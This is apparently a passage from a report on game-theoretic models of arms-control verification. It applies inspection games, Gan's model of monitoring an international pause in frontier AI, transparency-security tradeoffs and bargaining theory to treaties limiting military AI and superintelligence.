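For arms control, a better answer to Tsebelis is that inspectors can commit themselves in advance. Suppose A announces that it will inspect 25 percent of the time, or very slightly more, and that a device both states trust will make the random draw. B then has nothing to gain by violating, so it complies. A no longer suffers missed violations and bears only the cost of inspecting, so its average cost falls from 0.5 to 0.125. If B's loss from being caught is raised to 18, B still complies, but A can announce a rate of only 10 percent, which lowers its average cost to 0.05.

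The commitment has to bind A, because once B complies, A would do better to save the money and stop inspecting, and B would soon notice. A treaty can solve this by fixing both the inspection rate and the method of drawing inspections. Von Stengel (2014) points out in *Recursive Inspection Games* that only the inspector can take the lead in this way, because a state that has promised to comply can't openly announce that it will violate. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, uses games with announced inspections to examine which strategies deter violations and by how much. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the wider field, which has spread from arms control to auditing and environmental monitoring.

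Real inspections also raise false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) allowed for them in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. They also reported that various international safeguards systems already announced their procedures in advance. False alarms make compliance less attractive, so inspectors have to catch more violations to deter them. If a false accusation lowers B's payoff by 2 and happens 10 percent of the time when B complies, B gets −0.2 by complying, and the chance of catching a violation has to rise from 25 to 27.5 percent.

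The way a treaty rations inspections also affects deterrence. Von Stengel analyzes a game in which A has a fixed number of inspections to spread over several periods and B can count the visits. Suppose A has one inspection for four quarters, and B wants to violate once. A's best plan gives each of the first three quarters a 1 in 7 chance of an inspection and the last quarter a 4 in 7 chance. If the inspection comes before the last quarter, B knows that none is left and can violate safely, so B violates with a probability of 3 in 7 even when A commits to this plan. An independent 25 percent chance of inspection each quarter also averages one inspection a year, but it deters B in every quarter because B never learns that it is safe to violate.

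### Catching a breach in time

In the one-shot game, a violation fails if A finds it, but in an arms race A may find it too late to matter. The response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which a reply comes too late, therefore determines how often inspectors have to look.

Nuclear inspectors already work this way. In countries where it has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect a diversion within one month for material that could go into a bomb directly and has not been in a reactor, three months for such material that has been in a reactor, and one year for material that needs further processing such as enrichment. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should roughly match the time a state would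 need to convert the material into weapon components, assuming it has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made the other parts of the bomb.

The physics and engineering of the material largely fix these conversion times. For AI, the equivalent time can shrink while an agreement is in force, and Gan's model of a pause on the most capable AI systems shows how this affects the cost of monitoring.

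### The least that deters and the most that states will pay

In the model, two countries, one six months ahead of the other, consider a 36-month pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make against a country that cheats. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays 27 times m at the start and then either pauses or attempts a breakout by secretly advancing. Findings arrive at random times and are always true, and both countries see them. If a finding arrives within the response window, the other country can restart its own program, which turns the breakout into an ordinary race. Otherwise the breakout succeeds.

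Gan builds the payoffs from a few assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the most advanced AI at 4, and the two countries split that control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe, which would wipe out both values, is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs follow:

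- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

They have the order of a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

The compliance condition gives the least monitoring that will work. If the window lasts W months, a breakout escapes detection with probability e^(−mW). The cheat then gets 3.2, and otherwise it gets 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

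3.2 × e^(−mW) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mW)) ≤ 2.5, which reduces to mW ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

Under the participation condition, each country accepts only if 27m is no more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can't exceed 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. When the pause begins, the window is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.0319. This reduces each country's gain of 1.5 by 0.86.

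Monitoring at this level would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time and would take an average of 31 months to detect one. A country complies because breaking out, with a 68 percent chance of 3.2 and a 32 percent chance of 1.0, is worth the same 2.5 as pausing. A government might find it hard to accept a treaty under which about two in three breakouts would succeed. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would require m to be about 0.19, more than three times the level either country would accept.

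### Why the window shrinks

The pause stops both countries from building more capable models, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a secret program that starts later has more chips to close it.

In the model, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, the spread of ideas and techniques from the leader. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that is six months ahead, and it covers the last part mainly through its own research, which speeds up as its stock of chips grows.

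| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Least monitoring that deters (m) | Payoff after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the pause can't hold. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but the monitoring would cost each country more than the pause is worth to it.

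The date is sensitive to the price of monitoring and to how quickly the leader can restart.

| Cost of monitoring | Critical window in months | Pause holds until, with an instant restart | Pause holds until, if restarting takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.45 | Month 31.8 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | 6.89 | Month 18.9 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | 13.79 | Never | Never |

If the cost doubles, the critical window is longer than the 12 months available at the start, so the two countries never reach an agreement. If the cost halves, the agreement doesn't break down at month 31.8. By then the pause has only about four months left, which is less time than the follower needs to catch up, so the leader's scheduled restart comes first. Faster growth in computing power has about the same effect as a slow restart. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the pause holds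 only until month 10.9.

A detection standard that works at the start of the pause can therefore fail later. Suppose the countries agree to detect any breach within a year. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower will already have caught up, after 8.61 months. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time or an earlier scheduled restart. It also helps if the leader guards its techniques. If this halves diffusion, a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12.

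### Rivals close in strength

In this model, an agreement is harder when the two countries have equal computing power. A follower that matches the leader's computing power, but is still six months behind and gains nothing from diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country will accept. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, so the agreement could at least begin.

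If the two countries' models are equally capable, a country that cheats takes the lead as soon as it starts, so the window is zero. In that case, no amount of monitoring deters a breakout if any lead is enough to win. For these countries, Gan asks how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause.

| Lead that is decisive | Pause between equals holds until |
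|---|---|
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | Month 22.8 |

Equal rivals can therefore restrain each other only when a small lead is worth little. The same condition sustained restraint in the ordinary repeated game for drones and targeting software.

The main example assumes that each country would end up with half the control in an open race. If the leader expected 55 percent, the follower would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to cheat, and the pause would hold only until month 10.8. At 60 percent it would last less than three months. The main example also assumes that the leader's own secret advance would take 12 months to become decisive, whenever it began. If growing computing power shortens that time too, the pause would hold until month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

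### How dangerous a race has to be

Safety research can make the agreement last longer. During the pause both countries keep studying how to make AI safer, but the follower learns half as fast. If the agreement commits the follower to the leader's level of safety research, and inspectors verify this too, the chance of a catastrophe in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. When Gan reduces the 10 percent risk in the game by the same proportion, C rises from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries then have more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the pause holds until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

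The benefit of a pause depends on what happens after it. If the first country to complete its AI program ends the danger from both programs, the chance of a catastrophe is 7 percent with a 24-month pause and 80 percent with racing. If the follower's program continues and remains dangerous, the chance is 79 percent with the pause and 99 percent with racing.

Deterrence also requires that a country that catches a cheat be willing to restart its own program, which Gan calls the credible-response condition. In the notation used here, R must be greater than S. In the example, the victim gets 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from waiting, so it will restart. This can change if racing becomes more dangerous. Restarting would recover a share of control for the victim, but it would also add a second racing program, and the victim may prefer to let the cheat win. The game would then be Chicken, and no amount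 of monitoring would deter the cheat, because it would know that the victim would not restart.

The effect is easy to see in Gan's example when only the chance of a catastrophe in a joint race varies.

| Chance of catastrophe if both race | R | Critical window in months | Pause holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 17.3 | Never |
| 30% | 1.3 | 10.3 | About month 6 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 6.9 | Month 18.9 |
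| 50% | 0.7 | 4.9 | About month 28 |
| 60% | 0.4 | None | Never |

When the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent, racing is safe enough that the pause isn't worth the burden of policing it. As the danger grows, the countries accept a greater burden and the pause lasts longer. Once the chance passes about 53 percent, restarting is worth less to a country than the 0.6 it gets by waiting.

In Gan's own simulation, a joint race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the game. At that risk, the threat to restart isn't credible until 6.1 months into the pause, once safety research has made a race more survivable. The pause can then hold until month 10.4, but the countries would first have to get through six months without a credible threat. In another of Gan's scenarios, a race carries a 28 percent risk. The threat is then credible from the first day, but the pause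 is worth so little that it fails almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

This problem is awkward for advocates of a pause, who often stress how deadly a race would be. A government that fully believes them has a strong reason to sign an agreement but no good reason to retaliate against a violation. Hardware might solve this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes chips that only report how their owners use them, which still depend on a threat of punishment, from chips that block forbidden uses. The second kind would need no threat, if engineers could make it trustworthy.

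### From an AI pause to limits on weapons

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and no evidence shows how much a government values survival or control of advanced AI. The month in which the pause fails, 18.9, depends on these payoffs, so it is not a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it requires only a frozen gap and a growing stock of chips.

Racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of monitoring. A country that expects its rival to cheat from the start gets 1.0 by racing and an average of about 0.73 by pausing, even with monitoring that is just sufficient to deter cheating.

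Some of the simplifications make agreement look easier. The model assumes that findings are never false and that monitoring costs only money, although a state that opens its programs to inspectors may also expose military secrets. Others make agreement look harder. The game covers a single round of decisions, so it leaves out the prospect of renewing the pause, which would give both countries more to lose.

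The model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is a victory in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6, so the breakout would gain the follower nothing if only the finish mattered. A temporary lead is decisive only if the country can use it before its rival recovers, for example in a cyberattack or a war.

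The model describes a pause in frontier AI, so it applies to weapons limits only by analogy. The analogy works best where an agreement bans one use of equipment that both sides continue to build. Suppose two states allow remotely piloted drones but forbid drones that strike without a person's approval. Each state's fleet grows every year, and a software update could convert all of it. The number of banned weapons stays at zero, but each state could deploy more of them overnight, and its rival would have less time to respond before the balance shifts. Limiting the size of the fleets would slow this process.

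The analogy is weaker for weapons that need long, visible preparation. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* conceded that the Soviets might hide some. But they could not test the missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without revealing them, so the hidden missiles would never become a significant military force. Autonomous drones also need testing and training, but an army could do much of it in simulation or under cover of exercises with the permitted, remotely piloted version.

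## Models of the conflict between transparency and security

Monitoring can be expensive, and it can also expose a state's secrets. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may learn how the base is defended and what else is stored there, and the inspecting state could use that knowledge in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control.

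Models of this conflict try to explain why rival states arm against each other when they could negotiate the outcome that arming would lead to and save the expense. Military spending took about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other would cheat secretly on an agreement. But a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect its forces, so a theory also has to explain why states refuse to do this.

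### The game

State A watches state B, which may arm. They divide something valuable, such as influence over a disputed region, worth 1 per period in total. In each period A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept its share and whether to spend money on arming. Arming may take many periods to succeed. Once it does, A learns of it immediately and has to offer B a larger share, because B would now do better in a war.

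Without a deal, B arms. It also keeps monitors out, because they would learn things that could hurt it in a war, not because it wants to hide the arming, which A expects anyway. Refusing to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating, a point that Coe and Vaynman apply to Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

In a deal, B stops arming and A gives B a larger share in return. If A catches B arming, both go back to what they would have done without the deal.

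### Closed deals

In a closed deal, B admits nobody, and A relies on its own satellites, spies and intercepted communications. Whether B complies depends on six quantities:

- δ is the discount factor.
- λ is the chance that one period's effort to arm succeeds.
- p is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- a is what the effort costs B.
- G is how much better off B is once armed than if A catches and punishes it.
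- Q is the surplus, the value that the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war.

A closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + p(1 − λ)]Q ≥ δλG − a.

The right side is B's expected gain from one period of cheating, and the left side is its expected loss. B loses its reward if the arming succeeds, because A then sees it, or if the arming fails and A detects the attempt. The reward can't exceed Q, because A would then be better off without the deal.

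Suppose δ is 0.95, so that a payoff of 1 each period is worth 20 in total. An arms race would leave A with 16 and B with 3, which makes Q 1. If B managed to arm, it could get 7, and G is 4. Each effort to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.05 and succeeds one time in ten. The right side of the condition is 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.05, or 0.33, and the left side is 0.095 + 0.855p, so A has to detect about 27 percent of efforts per period. If arming would bring B 11 instead of 7, G is 8 and A has to detect about 72 percent.

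How much detection is needed depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a state that already has a hundred. They also expect warships to be easier to limit in a closed deal than cyber weapons of similar military value, since warships are large and look unlike anything civilian.

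### Open deals and the cap on openness

If A's own intelligence falls short, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or reporting data. This is an open deal. The compliance condition keeps the same form, with a higher p, but a second condition now applies because A could exploit what it learns. Let E be A's value from a conflict that it starts after inspecting B. Let N be B's value once armed, and V its value if it expels the inspectors and fails to arm. The security requirement is

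1 + δE + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − a ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right side is the total value that the two states can divide. The left side is the sum of what each could get by abandoning the deal, A by attacking or arming with its new knowledge and B by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The 1 is the value of the current period, which they have already divided. If the left side is larger, no division can keep both states in the deal.

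With the numbers above, N is 7 and V is 3, so E can be at most 16.65. A would get 16 in a conflict without inspections, so what its inspectors learn can add at most 0.65 to that.

To see how the two conditions interact, suppose A's own intelligence detects 10 percent of efforts, and each further 10 percentage points of detection shifts a fixed amount of conflict value from B to A.

| Conflict value shifted per 10 points | Lowest detection that deters B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Deal possible? |
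|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 75% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 32% | 43% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 36% | 32% | No |

The lowest detection rate that works rises down the table because conflict becomes more attractive to A, so A will give up less to reward B for complying. In the last row, any inspection good enough to reassure A would tempt A to use what it learned. A larger gain from arming makes both conditions harder to meet. If B could get 11 by arming, A would need to detect 80 percent of arming efforts even with the smallest leak, but a detection rate above 35 percent would be unsafe for B.

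In this model the deal fails because the inspecting state can't credibly promise to ignore what it sees. Trust in B's good intentions would not solve that.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict is most severe when the limited weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, needs inspections at a few large plants. A ban on turning that material into weapons could require inspections at many military bases, where the work is quick and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspections reveal less new information about a country with a free press and privately owned factories than about one whose army runs the factories and helps keep the government in power.

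A third party could inspect B and report only whether B had complied. Both states would have to trust the inspector to report violations and to keep its staff free of spies.

### Why a deal is otherwise always possible

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, E would stay at 16 and the security requirement would always hold. Coe and Vaynman prove that the two states could then always reach a deal, even if detection were imperfect and however much B stood to gain by arming.

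If A can detect cheating the moment it starts, a deal can benefit both states even if B can arm quickly and A can respond only slowly. The argument is that B could arm just as quickly without a deal, so signing gives it no head start, and A responds as fast as it would have anyway. As long as B complies, both states save the cost of arming.

The proof assumes periods so short that an effort to arm rarely succeeds within one. In the example, even perfect detection cannot sustain a deal once G exceeds about 10.5. If A could check and respond ten times as often, and each shorter effort cost a tenth as much and were a tenth as likely to succeed, a deal could hold at a G of 20 with about a 19 percent chance of detection per short period.

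Some breakouts in military AI may happen in a single step, such as when a software update converts a drone fleet overnight. If arming always succeeds in a single period, λ is 1 and p disappears from the compliance condition, which becomes δQ ≥ δG − a. In the example, a deal would then hold only if B gained less than about 1.05 from arming. Even perfect detection would not help, because A would find out only once B was already armed, and the deal would have made A give up its chance to act first. A cap on the size of the fleet would therefore be more effective than inspections of its software.

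### Two arming states and false alarms

Only B can arm in this version, whereas rivals in military AI could both do so. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and both watch. A closed deal then requires the surplus to cover both temptations at once:

δQ ≥ (δλG − a)/[λ + p(1 − λ)] for A, plus the same expression for B, each with its own numbers.

If both states have B's earlier values and Q is still 1, each has to detect about 66 percent of the other's efforts instead of 27 percent. If an arms race between two arming states costs twice as much, so that Q is 2, the figure returns to 27 percent. The main result therefore holds only if the surplus grows with the number of states that might cheat.

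The two states don't need to detect each other's efforts at the same rate. If B detects 90 percent of A's efforts, A needs to detect only about 51 percent of B's, provided that B gets at least 62 percent of the surplus. A state that is harder to monitor needs a larger reward for complying, which gives states a reason to stay hard to monitor.

Mutual inspection does not remove the security problem, because either state can expel the other's inspectors first and then exploit what its own inspectors have learned. If the conflict between transparency and security is too severe for even one of the states, they do not reach a deal.

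The extension keeps the assumption that a complying state never sets off an alarm. Coe and Vaynman expect that a modest rate of false alarms would leave their conclusions qualitatively the same. That is probably right, but the required level of detection can rise sharply. Suppose that a complying B triggers an alarm with probability q per period and that any alarm ends the deal permanently. In the original example, where only B can arm and G is 4, the required detection rises from 27 percent to 44 percent when q is 2 percent, and to 70 percent when q is 5 percent. When q is 10 percent, no level of detection is enough. Temporary punishments, like the price wars in Green and Porter's cartel model, would reduce this effect.

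### What inspectors of AI software would learn

AI software meets neither requirement well. A targeting program is small, engineers can copy or change it at almost any site, and it can look much like a civilian one. A therefore needs access to the program. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, states would have to agree on sharing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves), code, training data and logs, with privacy protections so that no state has to hand over everything.

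Training data could show an enemy which vehicles and places B's sensors have recorded, and logs could show how B's forces operate. Sharing the weights is more dangerous, because a copy of them is a working copy of the system, whereas an inspector who measures a warhead does not obtain one. A could also test a copied targeting model in private to find ways to fool it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an article on technology and arms control, reports that Hava Siegelmann warned at a 2019 colloquium of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that an enemy might make a tank look like a delivery truck to an AI system.

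Even full access might not settle whether B complies. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear monitoring relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable measurements. Methods for working out what happens inside neural networks don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An inspection could therefore raise E a lot and p only a little, which would be a steeper leak than any in the table.

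Inspectors may also use AI themselves. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues that a monitoring tool is easier to accept if the inspecting state can demonstrate exactly what it collects. A fixed camera can meet this test, but a human inspector can't, since nobody can control where a person looks or what they remember. AI does poorly because algorithms are often secret and even their designers can't fully explain the results. AI could also combine an apparently harmless detail with other intelligence, so B would no longer know what was safe to show. The article acknowledges that AI would help states analyze satellite images, which doesn't require B's consent, but predicts fewer agreements overall. AI tools have improved greatly since 2021, which strengthens both the case for their usefulness in monitoring and the concern about spying.

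Limits on large-scale AI development look more promising. *The Manhattan Trap* uses two criteria from Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and how deeply the technology is built into both armies and economies. On this basis, it argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a limit on building superintelligence is promising because superintelligence would need unusually large data centers. Since these are hard to hide, part of the limit could work as a closed deal.

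States could reduce what inspectors see at these sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers away from sensitive military installations. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that the danger of a race to superintelligence would justify accepting some leaks. In the model's terms, Q is large, which loosens both conditions. The paper acknowledges that its argument would be weaker if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

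Engineers are also working on inspections that reveal only whether a state complies, such as the limited software inspections described in *AI Verification*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Such inspections would raise p while keeping E low if both sides trusted them.

### When knowledge of a rival's strength makes a race safer

Inspections can show how strong a rival is as well as whether it complies. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model what such knowledge does when there is no agreement. Two states race to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and a known maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The chance of winning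 depends on the lead in performance and on the decisiveness of the race, m:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)).

With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20.

The winner deploys the technology, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. If a disaster occurs, both states get a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

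Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. If states know each other's capabilities as well as their own, they compete less when the gap is large and cut corners when it is small. In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the race completely safe, a gap of 0.3 leaves a 67 percent chance of disaster, and two equal states take no precautions.

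If each state knows only its own capability, weak states create most of the danger, because they suspect they are behind and cut corners to catch up. In the paper's main simulation, with η at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge when m is below about 6 and safer above that. A race in which states don't know even their own capability is always at least as safe as one with private knowledge, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

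Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But by their own figures the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, years after learning the truth, so mistaken fear can't explain most of the buildup. The model also describes accidents during development, which are a different danger from a large arsenal. Sputnik is a better example of the opposite effect, in which disclosure speeds up a race. The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite in 1957 showed that the two rivals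 were close, and the United States sped up its own satellite program.

In the basic model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. An extension lets both states cause accidents, as two armies that field AI can. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both take less care and the race becomes more dangerous.

The paper leaves agreements for later work, but its result bears on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that opening up to monitors never makes a later conflict costlier. If two rivals learn through inspections that they are almost equal in a technology where a small lead decides the race, and the deal then collapses, the race that follows could be more dangerous than if neither had looked. Fear of that race would increase Q and help to hold the deal together, but a collapse would do more damage. For drone software, where a small lead probably decides little,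 the same disclosure should make a race safer. The effect is harder to predict when the two states disagree about how decisive a technology is. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state may cut corners merely because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive.

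## Models of bargains between states with unequal stakes and private information

Even if two states could monitor each other easily and safely, one might refuse to sign an agreement. A state that is ahead in military AI usually has more to lose from a limit than one that is behind, so it will want something in return. The two then have to agree on compensation, although neither knows exactly what the deal is worth to the other.

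### Paying the state that loses

Suppose a leader gets 4 a year from racing and 3 from joint restraint, while a follower gets 1 from racing and 5 from restraint.

| | Both race | Both restrain | Both restrain, and the follower pays 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Follower | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 8 |

Restraint is efficient because it raises the total payoff from 5 to 8, but the leader loses 1 by accepting it. A threat to resume the race can't hold the leader to the agreement, because the leader prefers the race, but a payment from the follower can. The follower gains 4 from restraint, so any payment between 1 and 4 leaves both better off.

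The range of workable payments shrinks once each side can cheat. Suppose the leader could get 6 in a year by breaking out alone, on top of that year's payment, and the follower could get 7 by breaking out and withholding its payment. If either side breaks out, both race permanently from then on. With a payment of t and a discount factor of δ, the leader complies if t is at least 3/δ − 2, and the follower complies if t is at most 6δ − 2.

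| Discount factor | Least the leader needs | Most the follower will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 3.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 2.80 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 2.29 | 2.20 (no deal) |

The follower has to pay the leader in instalments, because a leader that had received the full payment at signing would still prefer racing to restraint.

The agreement could compensate the leader without money, by allowing it a larger drone fleet or through trade concessions from the follower. When a limit hurts the follower more, such as a freeze that locks in its inferiority, the leader has to compensate the follower instead. It could relax its restrictions on chip exports or share the civilian benefits of its AI. Chips are a risky form of compensation, though, because in Gan's model of an AI pause a growing stock of chips shortens the time that a secret breakout needs. Shared safety research is better,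 since it also makes the giver safer.

A payment that makes a rival stronger raises what political scientists call the relative-gains problem. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) defines this problem narrowly, as a state refusing every division of the benefits because it fears that its rival will later use its share to threaten it. Better terms alone won't solve the problem, because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its new strength.

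Linkage, or tying arms control to other disputes, gives the two sides more to trade, but it also gives each a reason to demand something in return for cooperating. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that a government that looks eager for an agreement invites its rival to demand political concessions for it. A Russian official who wanted to revive nuclear arms control, for example, would face colleagues who preferred to save it as leverage in talks over Ukraine. Weisiger sees the same logic in China's use of its hotline with Washington. The more the Americans stress the hotline's importance, the more China can signal resolve by not answering.

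### Why a worthwhile deal can fail

The leader in the example loses 1 from restraint but would like the follower to believe it loses 3. The follower gains 4 but would like to appear to gain 2. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) examines whether any bargaining procedure could overcome this problem for a buyer and a seller of a single object, which here is the leader's restraint.

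The revelation principle makes it possible to analyze every bargaining procedure at once. For any form of bargaining, including one that allows bluffs and walkouts, there is an equivalent procedure in which each side privately reports its true value to a coordinator, who works out what each would have done in the original bargaining and announces the same result. Neither side has a reason to lie, because the coordinator already uses the strategy that side would have chosen for itself. Therefore, if no honest procedure of this kind can reach a result, no other procedure can either.

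Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can meet all of these requirements when the possible values of buyer and seller overlap:

- Honest reporting is each side's best choice.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The deal happens whenever it is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, and only then.
- No outsider puts in money.

Suppose the leader knows its loss from a deal and the follower knows its gain, but each knows only that the other's figure lies between 0 and 4, with every value equally likely. A deal goes ahead whenever the reported gain exceeds the reported loss. The follower then pays the loss that the leader reports, and the leader receives the gain that the follower reports. Neither side gains by lying, because its report doesn't affect its own price. But in the example the follower pays 1 and the leader receives 4, so an outsider must supply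 the remaining 3. The outsider pays 0.67 on average over all possible pairs of values, including those with no deal. By the theorem, no rule can secure every deal in which the gain exceeds the loss with a smaller average subsidy.

Without a subsidy, the best possible rule produces a deal only when the follower's gain exceeds the leader's loss by at least 1. It misses 44 percent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable, so the two states still get 84 percent of the possible benefit. A simple procedure does equally well. Both sides name a price simultaneously, and if the follower offers at least what the leader asks, they split the difference. In equilibrium, a leader that loses 1 asks for 1.67 and a follower that gains 4 offers 3, so they settle on 2.33. If the follower gained only 1.8, it would offer 1.53 and the talks would fail, although a payment of 1.4 would have suited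 both.

The theorem applies only when the leader might lose more from restraint than the follower would gain. If everyone knew that the leader would lose at most 2 and the follower would gain at least 2, a payment of 2 would always work. Governments that disagree about the dangers of military AI may well lack that certainty. The result also depends on how the parties value money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the usual assumption that the value of the object and the value of money simply add up, and shows that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect preferences too strongly. Linking issues makes bargaining more complicated, because each side then has more to hide. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies the smallest extension of the problem, in which two parties negotiate over two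 assets, and each party's private information already has three dimensions.

### When the secret is strength

Private information can also block a deal that everyone knows is worthwhile. In *Mechanism design goes to war*, Fey and Ramsay (2009) consider two states that dispute something worth 1, such as a territory. Either can start a war at any time, even after hearing the final offer, and war is always wasteful. If the only secret is how much each state would suffer from fighting, a fixed division prevents war by giving each state a share equal to its known chance of winning, which is more than it would expect to get from a war.

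Bargaining is harder when each state's strength is secret. Suppose each state is strong with probability 0.4 and weak otherwise, and only it knows which. A strong state beats a weak one three times in four, evenly matched states each win half the time, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. A strong state therefore expects 0.6 of the prize from fighting a weak rival and 0.4 from fighting a strong one, or 0.52 on average.

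With these numbers, no procedure can always keep the peace. If one did, a weak state could copy a strong state and get the same settlement without risking war, so both types would have to expect the same share. That share would have to be at least 0.52, or strong states would fight. The two states together would then need at least 1.04, but the prize is only 1.

An outsider could close this gap by adding 0.04, but in some cases Fey and Ramsay consider, the subsidy could be as large as the whole prize. Letting a third party withhold part of the prize doesn't help, because it leaves less to satisfy strong states. Peace is easier to guarantee when war is more destructive. If fighting destroyed a quarter of the prize, a strong state would expect only 0.49 from war, and both states would always accept an even split. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay conclude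 more generally that uncertainty about the other side's strength is a much greater obstacle to guaranteed peace than uncertainty about its costs.

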